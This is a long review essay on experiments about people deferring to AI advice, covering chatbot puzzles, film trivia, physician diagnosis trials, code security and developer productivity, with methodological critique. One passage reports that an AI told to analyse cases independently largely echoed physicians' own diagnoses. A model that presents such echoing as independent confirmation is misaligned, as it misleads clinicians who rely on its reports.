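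Participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. The result for intelligence may have arisen because only people who could solve the widget puzzle unaided had an answer to compare with the chatbot's.

### Surrender and automation bias

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, or "artificial cognition", which is reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. On the widget question, System 1 produces the wrong answer of 100 minutes, and System 2 may correct this to 5. A person with a chatbot can take an answer from System 3 before using System 2 at all.

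Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive offloading, in which people use the AI as an aid to their own reasoning, from cognitive surrender, in which they adopt its answer with minimal scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave compares offloading to using a calculator for one step of a problem. In surrender, the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it without noticing that they have handed it over. Nave says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026) that surrender makes sense when the AI is right.

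They argue that surrender goes further than automation bias, which they describe as particular errors of omission and commission. Surrender is meant to be a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. It would include cases where people adopt a right answer and so make no error, and it would explain why people become more confident as well as less accurate.

The experiments offer little evidence for the distinction between surrender and offloading. Of the trials in which a person opened the chat and received a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave counted those where the person followed it as surrender (73%) and those where the person rejected it and solved the puzzle as offloading (20%). In the remaining 7%, people rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Following a wrong answer is also an error of commission. A participant who had already settled on 100 minutes and asked the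 chatbot to confirm it would count as surrendering, as would one who read its explanation carefully and found it convincing. Researchers could separate these people from those who never thought about the puzzle by asking participants for an answer before the chat opens or an explanation afterwards.

Shaw and Nave also argue that feedback should weaken deference if people are simply following an AI they believe to be accurate. When participants received both feedback and rewards, the share of the AI's wrong answers that they followed fell from 80% to 58%. They still followed more than half, but they had little opportunity to learn how unreliable the chatbot was, because each had only six puzzles with it and it was set to be wrong on about three.

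"Cognitive surrender" is a convenient name for taking a whole answer from a chatbot. The experiments also measured users' confidence, which older studies of automation bias seldom did, but they have not shown that a different process is at work. Skitka had already concluded that people make errors of commission because they fail to check.

### Six questions about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether a chatbot makes people less willing to admit that they don't know something, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Their paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write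 about online, and a model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong. For example, Asenath has a pet cat in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, but the model's answers included a monkey, a falcon and a dove.

In Study 1a, participants with AI could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. From Study 1b on, the researchers instead showed one of three answers they had saved for each question. In Studies 2 to 4, they offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know".

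| Study | Stakes | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | none | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | none | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | none | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | none | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | none | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

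The "I don't know" columns show what the researchers call judgment suspension, which includes blank answers and random typing. Some of the people counted as admitting ignorance may therefore just not have bothered to answer. The basic payment was 30 pence, and copying an answer from the screen takes little effort. Even so, access to the AI nearly eliminated judgment suspension in every experiment.

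Correct answers fell by more than half in the groups without stakes, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right, rather than using the AI only to fill in blanks. An ordinary guess was often good enough, because the researchers accepted "a car" for the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and green, brown or blue for the turtle in *Momo*. A participant who copied "Fiat 500" or "monkey" lost the credit that "a car" or "a cat" would have earned.

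Two of the 18 saved AI answers also contained something on the researchers' list of acceptable answers: a green turtle and a white football kit. If the researchers gave credit for both, someone who copied every AI answer would have scored about 11% on average. Participants with AI and no stakes scored between 7% and 11%, about what they would have got by copying.

People don't always defer this much. In *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, a University of Milano-Bicocca report on two experiments with 89 people and seven artificial advisers, participants relied too much on their own judgment and too little on the advice. The film trivia experiment may have had the opposite result because most of its participants had no firm answers of their own. When they answered without AI and with nothing at stake, their confidence averaged only 29.6 out of 100.

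### Comparing confidence with accuracy

News reports combined results from different experiments as if they came from one. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" figures come from Study 1b, the accuracy figures are averages across the groups without stakes in Studies 2 to 4, and only Study 2 measured confidence. The OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, repeated the combination. In Study 2, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. The researchers suspect that asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess.

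Study 2 is therefore the most suitable for comparing confidence with accuracy. Among participants without stakes, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 27.6% to 10.0%.

An answer of "I don't know" counts as not correct, because the researchers divided correct answers by all six questions. They also asked for confidence after every question, apparently including those people had declined to answer. Someone who writes "I don't know" and rates their confidence at zero therefore lowers both average accuracy and average confidence, and people without AI did this far more often.

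Including the questions people declined to answer could have made their confidence without AI look artificially low, but the effect is too small to matter much. Without AI, people answered 82.7% of the questions and got 33% of those answers right. If they rated their confidence at zero whenever they declined, their average confidence in the answers they gave was 29.6 / 0.827, or about 36%. With AI, the same calculation gives 77% confidence and 10% accuracy. Some people who declined may instead have reported high confidence that they didn't know, but then the average confidence in answers given without AI would be even lower.

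If we read the ratings as percentages, people without AI were overconfident by about 2 percentage points and people with it by about 67. The group without AI was well calibrated, but only on average. The increase in overconfidence is much larger than in Shaw and Nave's experiments, mainly because their chatbot was right half the time and this one was almost never right.

### Ten-cent stakes and advice nobody asked for

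Under the payment rule, answering a question is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 3, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded participants of this rule before every question. The reminders raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Reminded participants with AI also asked for advice on fewer of the six questions, an average of 4.53 instead of 5.27, and gave more correct answers. They may have trusted their own guesses more or looked the answers up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record.

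The financial stakes fell far short of eliminating the AI's effect. Based on the Study 3 averages, a participant without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and one with AI would lose about 36 cents. A participant who answered "I don't know" to all six would lose nothing.

In Study 2, the AI's wrong answers seem to have convinced participants. Those with AI and stakes had an average confidence of 73.5, and anyone who really is that likely to be right should answer. Participants without AI had an average confidence of only 37.7 and still answered 79% of the questions. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer may lower the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation is that people with AI were more convinced they were right. The averages give no sign that they answered on weaker conviction, although averages can't show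 how each person decided.

Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments with stakes supported the prediction. In Study 3, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that stakes and AI acted largely independently. This is true in percentage points, but the share with AI was so close to zero that a 6-point rise more than quadrupled it.

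In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it, as summaries now do above search results. The results were nearly the same as in Study 3. Without stakes, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% and correct answers from 27% to 7%. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that showing people an AI's answer is not the same as letting them decide whether to consult a live chatbot. The difference seems to have had little effect on how often people said "I don't know", which was rare whether they had a live model, saved answers on request or answers they had not asked for.

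### What carries over to better models

These experiments differ from ordinary use, where chatbots have no hidden instructions to give wrong answers and most people also ask questions a model can answer. Marcoccia and colleagues used a model's real mistakes, but they chose the questions and the model to produce those mistakes. In July 2026, they put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often answered the others correctly. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right, by the researchers' list of acceptable answers.

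A participant who copied either model would have scored 83%, about three times the average without AI. The 76% confidence that looked far too high in Study 2 would then have been slightly too low. The fall in accuracy and the size of the overconfidence are therefore specific to Step 3.5 Flash on these questions, and are weak evidence about chatbots in general. People might say "I don't know" just as rarely with a reliable model, but relying on it would usually be sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues note that they have not tested this.

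Shaw and Nave's results can be adjusted for a different error rate. If the chatbot is right on a share p of the puzzles, and people consult and follow it as they did in Study 1, then

change in accuracy = 25.2 × p − 14.3 × (1 − p)

in percentage points. With p at 0.5, access to the chatbot raises accuracy by about 5 points, and with p at 0.95 by about 23. The chatbot lowers average accuracy only if it is right on fewer than about 36% of the puzzles. This assumes that people would not change their behaviour as they learned how reliable it was, and it treats every mistake as equally costly.

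People's responses to wrong answers are more likely to carry over. Most of those who consulted the AI when it was wrong took its answer, and in Shaw and Nave's third experiment they were about as confident as when it was right. A better model would give people fewer wrong answers, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they would catch a larger share of them. The aid in Skitka's experiment was also usually right, and students still followed most of its wrong instructions.

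The remaining errors may also be harder to find. A user can check the claim that 100 machines need 100 minutes with a little arithmetic, but a mistake in a long memo may take hours to find. On the other hand, most participants knew little about the films and had only cents at stake. Neither team tested people with professional training in the subject and responsibility for the outcome.

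## Trials with physicians given correct and incorrect AI advice

In trials, physicians have both failed to benefit from good AI advice and followed bad advice, even though they should be harder to mislead than people answering film trivia. Physicians know the subject and are used to weighing other people's opinions.

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%. Access to GPT-4 therefore did little to improve the physicians' scores, although the confidence interval includes a modest benefit.

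### Planted errors and AI-trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a trial on the second problem. The trial ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025 and recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

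Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, conventional references, both or neither. Half the physicians got GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by a trained doctor.

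For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their top diagnosis and up to three next steps. Under the scoring rules in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), a plausible diagnosis earned 1 point, and supporting or opposing findings earned 1 point if partly correct and 2 if fully correct. The top diagnosis earned 2 points if it was the best answer and 1 if it was merely reasonable. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. Free-text answers leave room for judgment, and a marker who knew the groups might have been stricter with one of them.

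| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages for the second group include the three cases in which it received sound advice. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the adjusted fall in the diagnostic score on the other three was about 28 points. On the same assumption, the unadjusted figures imply that physicians still chose the correct top diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

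The trial did not measure the physicians' confidence. Qazi and colleagues registered and reported two outcomes, the diagnostic score and the score for the final diagnosis. The trial is therefore evidence of automation bias but not of overconfidence, because a physician who adopted a wrong diagnosis may have been sure of it, or may have had doubts and run out of time.

It also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference may combine a benefit from good advice in one group with harm from bad advice in the other. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy below its level without AI.

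The 20 hours of training did not protect these physicians, even though it had covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The training may still have helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that every participant had received it, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The same group has since tested behavioural nudges as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

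### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

Physicians in Goh's trial scored far below the model they were using, while those in Qazi's trial followed some of the errors planted in the AI's advice. The same physician can reject correct advice and accept wrong advice, because physicians compare an AI's suggestion with their own impression of the case. A correct suggestion can look implausible to a physician whose impression is firm but wrong, and a physician with only a vague impression may accept a wrong suggestion that fits most of the symptoms.

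Goh's physicians may not have rejected good advice. Sánchez lists the researchers' proposed explanations, which include weak prompts, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions, but the trial did not test any of them. Physicians who wrote weak prompts may never have received the advice for which GPT-4 scored 92%.

A trial in Spain recorded both good and bad AI advice, and the errors were the AI's own rather than planted by the researchers. The trial, reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), had 13 family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients in April and May 2025. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, the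 assistant produced suggestions that the doctors did not see. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. With the assistant, the adjusted chance that at least one was correct rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. The researchers also counted how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestion:

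| Assistant's leading suggestion | Doctor saw it | Doctor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Doctors made the same mistake as the assistant 57% of the time when they saw its wrong suggestion and 40% of the time when it was hidden, so the 57% alone would exaggerate the assistant's influence. The adjusted difference of 17 points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could be due to chance. The totals imply that doctors gave the right first diagnosis in 6 of the 51 consultations where they saw a wrong suggestion, compared with 14 of the 47 where it was hidden.

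The doctors also underused the assistant. In 16 of the 89 consultations where its leading suggestion was correct, the doctor put a different diagnosis first. Telling these doctors to trust the assistant less might have reduced the 57%, but it would probably have reduced the 82% too. To improve both figures, they would need to better distinguish its right suggestions from its wrong ones.

Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the assistant helped most on the hardest cases, raising accuracy by about 44 points in the hardest quarter, and slightly lowered accuracy on the easiest. But they classed a case as hard if doctors without the assistant had done badly on it. If those doctors were just unlucky on a case, it would look hard and the assistant would seem to help a lot on it. This regression to the mean also complicates the Dunning-Kruger effect.

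People defer to bad advice from other people as well as from machines. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by similar amounts whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

### Whether the AI or the physician goes first

If physicians judge advice against their own impression, it should matter whether they form one before seeing the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 US physicians between December 2024 and January 2025 (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). The trial used a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions and the same six cases as Goh and colleagues.

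In one group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the AI and read its analysis before answering. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional references, then gave the AI the case and their answers. The AI produced its own analysis and a table that compared its view with the physician's and criticised each diagnosis. The physicians could then revise their answers. Two physicians marked each case without knowing which group it came from.

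Physicians scored 75% before seeing any AI output, 82% with the AI as a second opinion and 85% with the AI first. Both gains were statistically significant, at 6.8 points for the second opinion (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 points for AI first (4.7 to 15). The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (−1.7 to 7.6). The AI alone averaged 87%. The second-opinion group was revising its own earlier answers, so part of its gain may have come from reconsidering the case.

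The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, which made up only 4 of the 19 points. On these, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16). In the second-opinion group, scores on this part rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12, or about 8% of cases.

Everett and colleagues suspect that physicians who see the AI's answer first anchor on it, meaning that their own answer shifts towards it. Their trial can't confirm this, because these physicians gave no answer before seeing the AI's. The AI was also usually right, so anchoring on it would have raised their scores.

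The researchers did find evidence that the AI anchored on the physicians' answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received the physician's answers and 3% of the time when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's view, but it evidently did not keep the two separate. A physician who took the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would have given it too much weight.

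A larger study offers better evidence of anchoring by people. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment on diagnosing skin conditions that Xu and colleagues published in August 2026. The nearly 800 participants ranged from members of the public to primary care physicians. Those who saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgment deferred to it more, physicians included. Showing the AI's suggestion first may therefore raise average scores when the model is better than the physician, but also make the model's mistakes harder to catch.

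Overall, though, the physicians in Xu's study remained about as accurate when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, which seems to conflict with Qazi's result. Experience may account for some of the difference. Medical students in Xu's study deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, and Qazi's trial was open to doctors with only provisional registration. The tasks also differed, and a doctor can check a suggested skin condition against what they see.

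Experience does not always fully protect physicians from incorrect AI advice. Sánchez reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was incorrect. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Everett and colleagues asked about confidence only in a survey at the end. In the AI-first group 96% agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses, and 97% agreed in the second-opinion group. Their scores had also risen, so the extra confidence may have been justified. Confidence ratings for each answer could have tested this, especially in the 12 cases in which the final diagnosis or next steps got worse.

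### Lay readers of medical answers

People without medical training have less knowledge to check an AI's answer against. In Xu's study, explanations written by an LLM raised lay participants' accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong.

In an earlier study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (preprint 2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how medical answers look to such readers. They took 150 health questions and doctors' replies from an online service and had an LLM answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers labelled 56% of the answers high accuracy and 44% low accuracy. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so not all of them were plainly wrong.

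Across three experiments, 300 people recruited online read a random selection of answers. When they did not know the source, they rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. They rated high-accuracy AI answers better than the doctors' answers. Digital Health Insights covered the research under the headline *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), but the participants were reading answers to other people's questions and had no treatment decision to make.

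One of the experiments asked 98 people to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. For low-accuracy AI answers, their confidence averaged 3.94 when they guessed correctly and 4.02 when they did not, so it was no guide to which guesses were right. However, these ratings were about who wrote the answer, and participants could have been better or worse at judging whether the advice was sound.

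### From written cases to the clinic

The physician trials by Qazi, Everett and Goh are small. Each tested between 44 and 70 people and used six cases. A different choice of cases, or more obvious planted errors, could have noticeably changed the results.

Qazi and colleagues put errors into half the cases that one group saw, far more than a current model would probably make on similar cases. GPT-4 alone already scored about 90% on the cases that Goh and Everett used. If physicians responded to each error as they did in Qazi's trial, but only 5% of cases contained one, the average loss would be about 1.4 points instead of 14. However, physicians might catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, because someone who gets three bad recommendations in an afternoon has more reason to become suspicious than someone who gets one a month.

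Written cases also supply the relevant history, examination findings and test results, which a doctor in a clinic has to gather. In practice, a wrong first diagnosis might be corrected when a test comes back or the patient returns, or it might delay treatment. None of these trials involved real patients, so they cannot show how often following bad advice would cause harm.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports an early randomized trial in real clinics. The researchers checked whether physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments, and could not reliably tell the notes of physicians who had its help from the notes of those who did not. This suggests that wholesale copying was uncommon, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the notes cannot show whether the physicians would have caught a wrong assessment.

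## Perceived and measured gains among programmers, office workers and students

Markers scored every answer in the physician trials, but most people who use AI at work or in class have to judge for themselves how much it helps. When they say it helps, they may mean that they work faster, do better work or are learning, and AI can improve one of these while harming another. In most studies that compare users' beliefs with measurements, people overestimated how much AI helped, though participants in an early trial of GitHub Copilot underestimated it.

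### Code security in 2022

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, studied security, a quality that users cannot see by running their code. They gave 47 people, mostly university students, short programming tasks that are easy to solve insecurely. For example, careless code for adding a name to a database lets an attacker insert commands. Thirty-three participants could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, a model older than ChatGPT, and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web.

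| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

Participants also rated how secure they thought each answer was. On all five tasks, the group with AI gave higher average ratings.

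The assistant often produced code that worked but was unsafe. One participant received a message-signing function with a missing line, used the error messages to work out what to add, wrote tests, and submitted the code once it passed. The tests checked only whether the function signed messages, so they could not detect that it did so insecurely. On the file task, people who wrote secure code either already knew about the problem or came across it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that the AI users searched the web less.

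Participants who trusted the assistant less tended to write more secure code. On the file task, AI users with secure answers rated their trust at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers. But only four AI users had secure answers, and they may have distrusted the assistant because they knew more about security.

The study is too small to support firm conclusions. Among participants who wrote insecure encryption code, those with AI rated its security at 3.5 on average and those without AI at 2.0, but the group without AI had only two people. When the researchers pooled all the tasks and adjusted for experience, the effect of AI on security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The error rates also come from a model that is now outdated.

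### Experienced developers in early 2025

Programmers can also misjudge how fast they work, even though speed can be timed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

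| Estimate | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, while the measured effect implies 119. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what the developers believed. The extra time did not seem to improve quality, since the researchers found the submitted code about equally good with and without AI, and developers spent about as long on changes after review either way.

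The developers could ignore the AI whenever they expected it not to help, but in the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, they used it on about 84% of the tasks where they could. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism about AI as a likely cause of the slowdown as well as a finding. They also point to the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size (more than a million lines of code on average) and the share of AI suggestions the developers accepted (fewer than 44%). Someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code might have gained a lot from the same tools.

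### Developers with newer tools

The 19% slowdown is no longer a good estimate for current tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, as developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code that can carry out a task by themselves. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they no longer trust the method because so many developers had become unwilling to work without AI that the experiment was losing the people and tasks for which AI helped most.

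In METR's (2026) raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI among returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. But between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off other developers. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

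Developers' expectations had some basis in this second experiment. TFD's reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

Self-reports suggest much larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Asked how much more valuable their work had become, they gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. The speed and value estimates can both be right. Someone who builds a data dashboard in one hour instead of six has worked six times as fast, but if they would not have built it by hand, they have not saved five hours, and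 the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

METR has reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among other developers. That does not prove the respondents wrong, since they did different work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

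METR knew of no study besides its 2025 trial that had collected beliefs and measured effects for the same developers on the same scale. The gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement therefore comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools. Developers who say today that AI makes them faster are probably right, but how much they overestimate the gain is unknown.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares participants who each used one of two Anthropic models to make the same program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone uses AI, this design avoids the problem of developers who are unwilling to work without it, but it measures the gain from a better model rather than the gain from using AI at all.

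MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which developers using AI wrote much more code but did not release proportionately more new software. A programmer may be right about how quickly they write code and still overestimate how much sooner a product will be ready.

### Office tasks that take a minute or two

Many people use chatbots for small jobs such as checking a sentence or adding two numbers. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies of such tasks with 2,691 people. The researchers wrote 24 tasks that a person could each finish alone in under five minutes. Half were easier versions of the others, such as naming one Olympic medallist instead of five.

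In Study 2, one group predicted how much time and mental effort the tasks would take, both with and without a chatbot. Other people then did the tasks either with or without one and rated their effort on a seven-point scale.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |

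Participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, a saving that could be due to chance. Almost all of the error came from their estimates of how long tasks would take with AI, since they predicted their unaided times well. They expected help from another participant to save only about 11 seconds.

People seem to have overlooked the time needed to write the prompt. This took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than they expected the whole task to take, even though 41% of prompts were copied from the instructions. On the easier versions, AI users took 70.2 seconds and people working alone took 60.2. If easy and hard versions counted equally, AI must have saved about 25 seconds on the harder ones. People therefore overestimated a real saving on the harder versions and expected a saving on the easier ones, where AI users were slower.

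In Study 1, people also underestimated how often they would use AI. One group predicted they would use it for 33% of the tasks, but a second group, free to choose, used it for 47%. For five of the tasks, including 27 + 56, about 2% of the first group predicted they would use AI, while between 21% and 54% of the second group did. Offering people a chatbot in an experiment may encourage them to use it, so these usage rates may be higher than in daily life.

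Experience with the chatbot did not correct the error. In Study 3, participants did two tasks either alone or with AI, then chose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that the easy tasks would be faster without it. The lost time hardly matters on a task that takes about a minute, but the result suggests that people do not learn how much time AI saves simply by using it.

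### Why ease can feel like speed or quality

People rarely time themselves, and they judge how a task is going partly by how hard it feels. AI can make work feel easier without making it faster, so people who use effort as a guide to time will overestimate how much time it saved them. In Yu and colleagues' second study, AI lowered reported effort by about a quarter but time by only 8%. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a similar result among 1,237 people, who found tasks less effortful with AI but took as long as people without it.

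The METR recordings show how this could happen. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. An hour split this way may feel shorter than an hour of continuous coding. Developers also did each task only once, so to estimate the 20% saving they had to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI.

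None of these experiments tested the explanation directly, which would require making a task feel easier without changing how long it takes. Becker and colleagues say it is unclear whether trading speed for ease contributed to the slowdown. Some of their developers said that AI made the work take less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the study. In Yu and colleagues' first study, however, people who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99), perhaps because they had chosen it for the harder tasks.

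Users may also judge the benefit by how much of the AI's output they accept. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), surveys generally find that developers who accept more suggestions feel more productive. Perry and colleagues cite a study of GitHub Copilot in which perceived productivity was related to the number of accepted suggestions but not to coding time.

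Ease can mislead users about quality for a similar reason. Someone who writes encryption code by hand has to look up how it works, and may find a warning about unsafe methods on the way. The difficulty makes them aware that there is something they don't understand. When an assistant produces working code at once, users don't get that signal and have less reason to suspect a fault.

### What users judged accurately

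Users predicted some things accurately. People in Yu and colleagues' second study correctly predicted how long the tasks would take without AI and how little effort they would take with it. The METR developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. They misjudged the difference that AI made, which they had never been able to observe directly.

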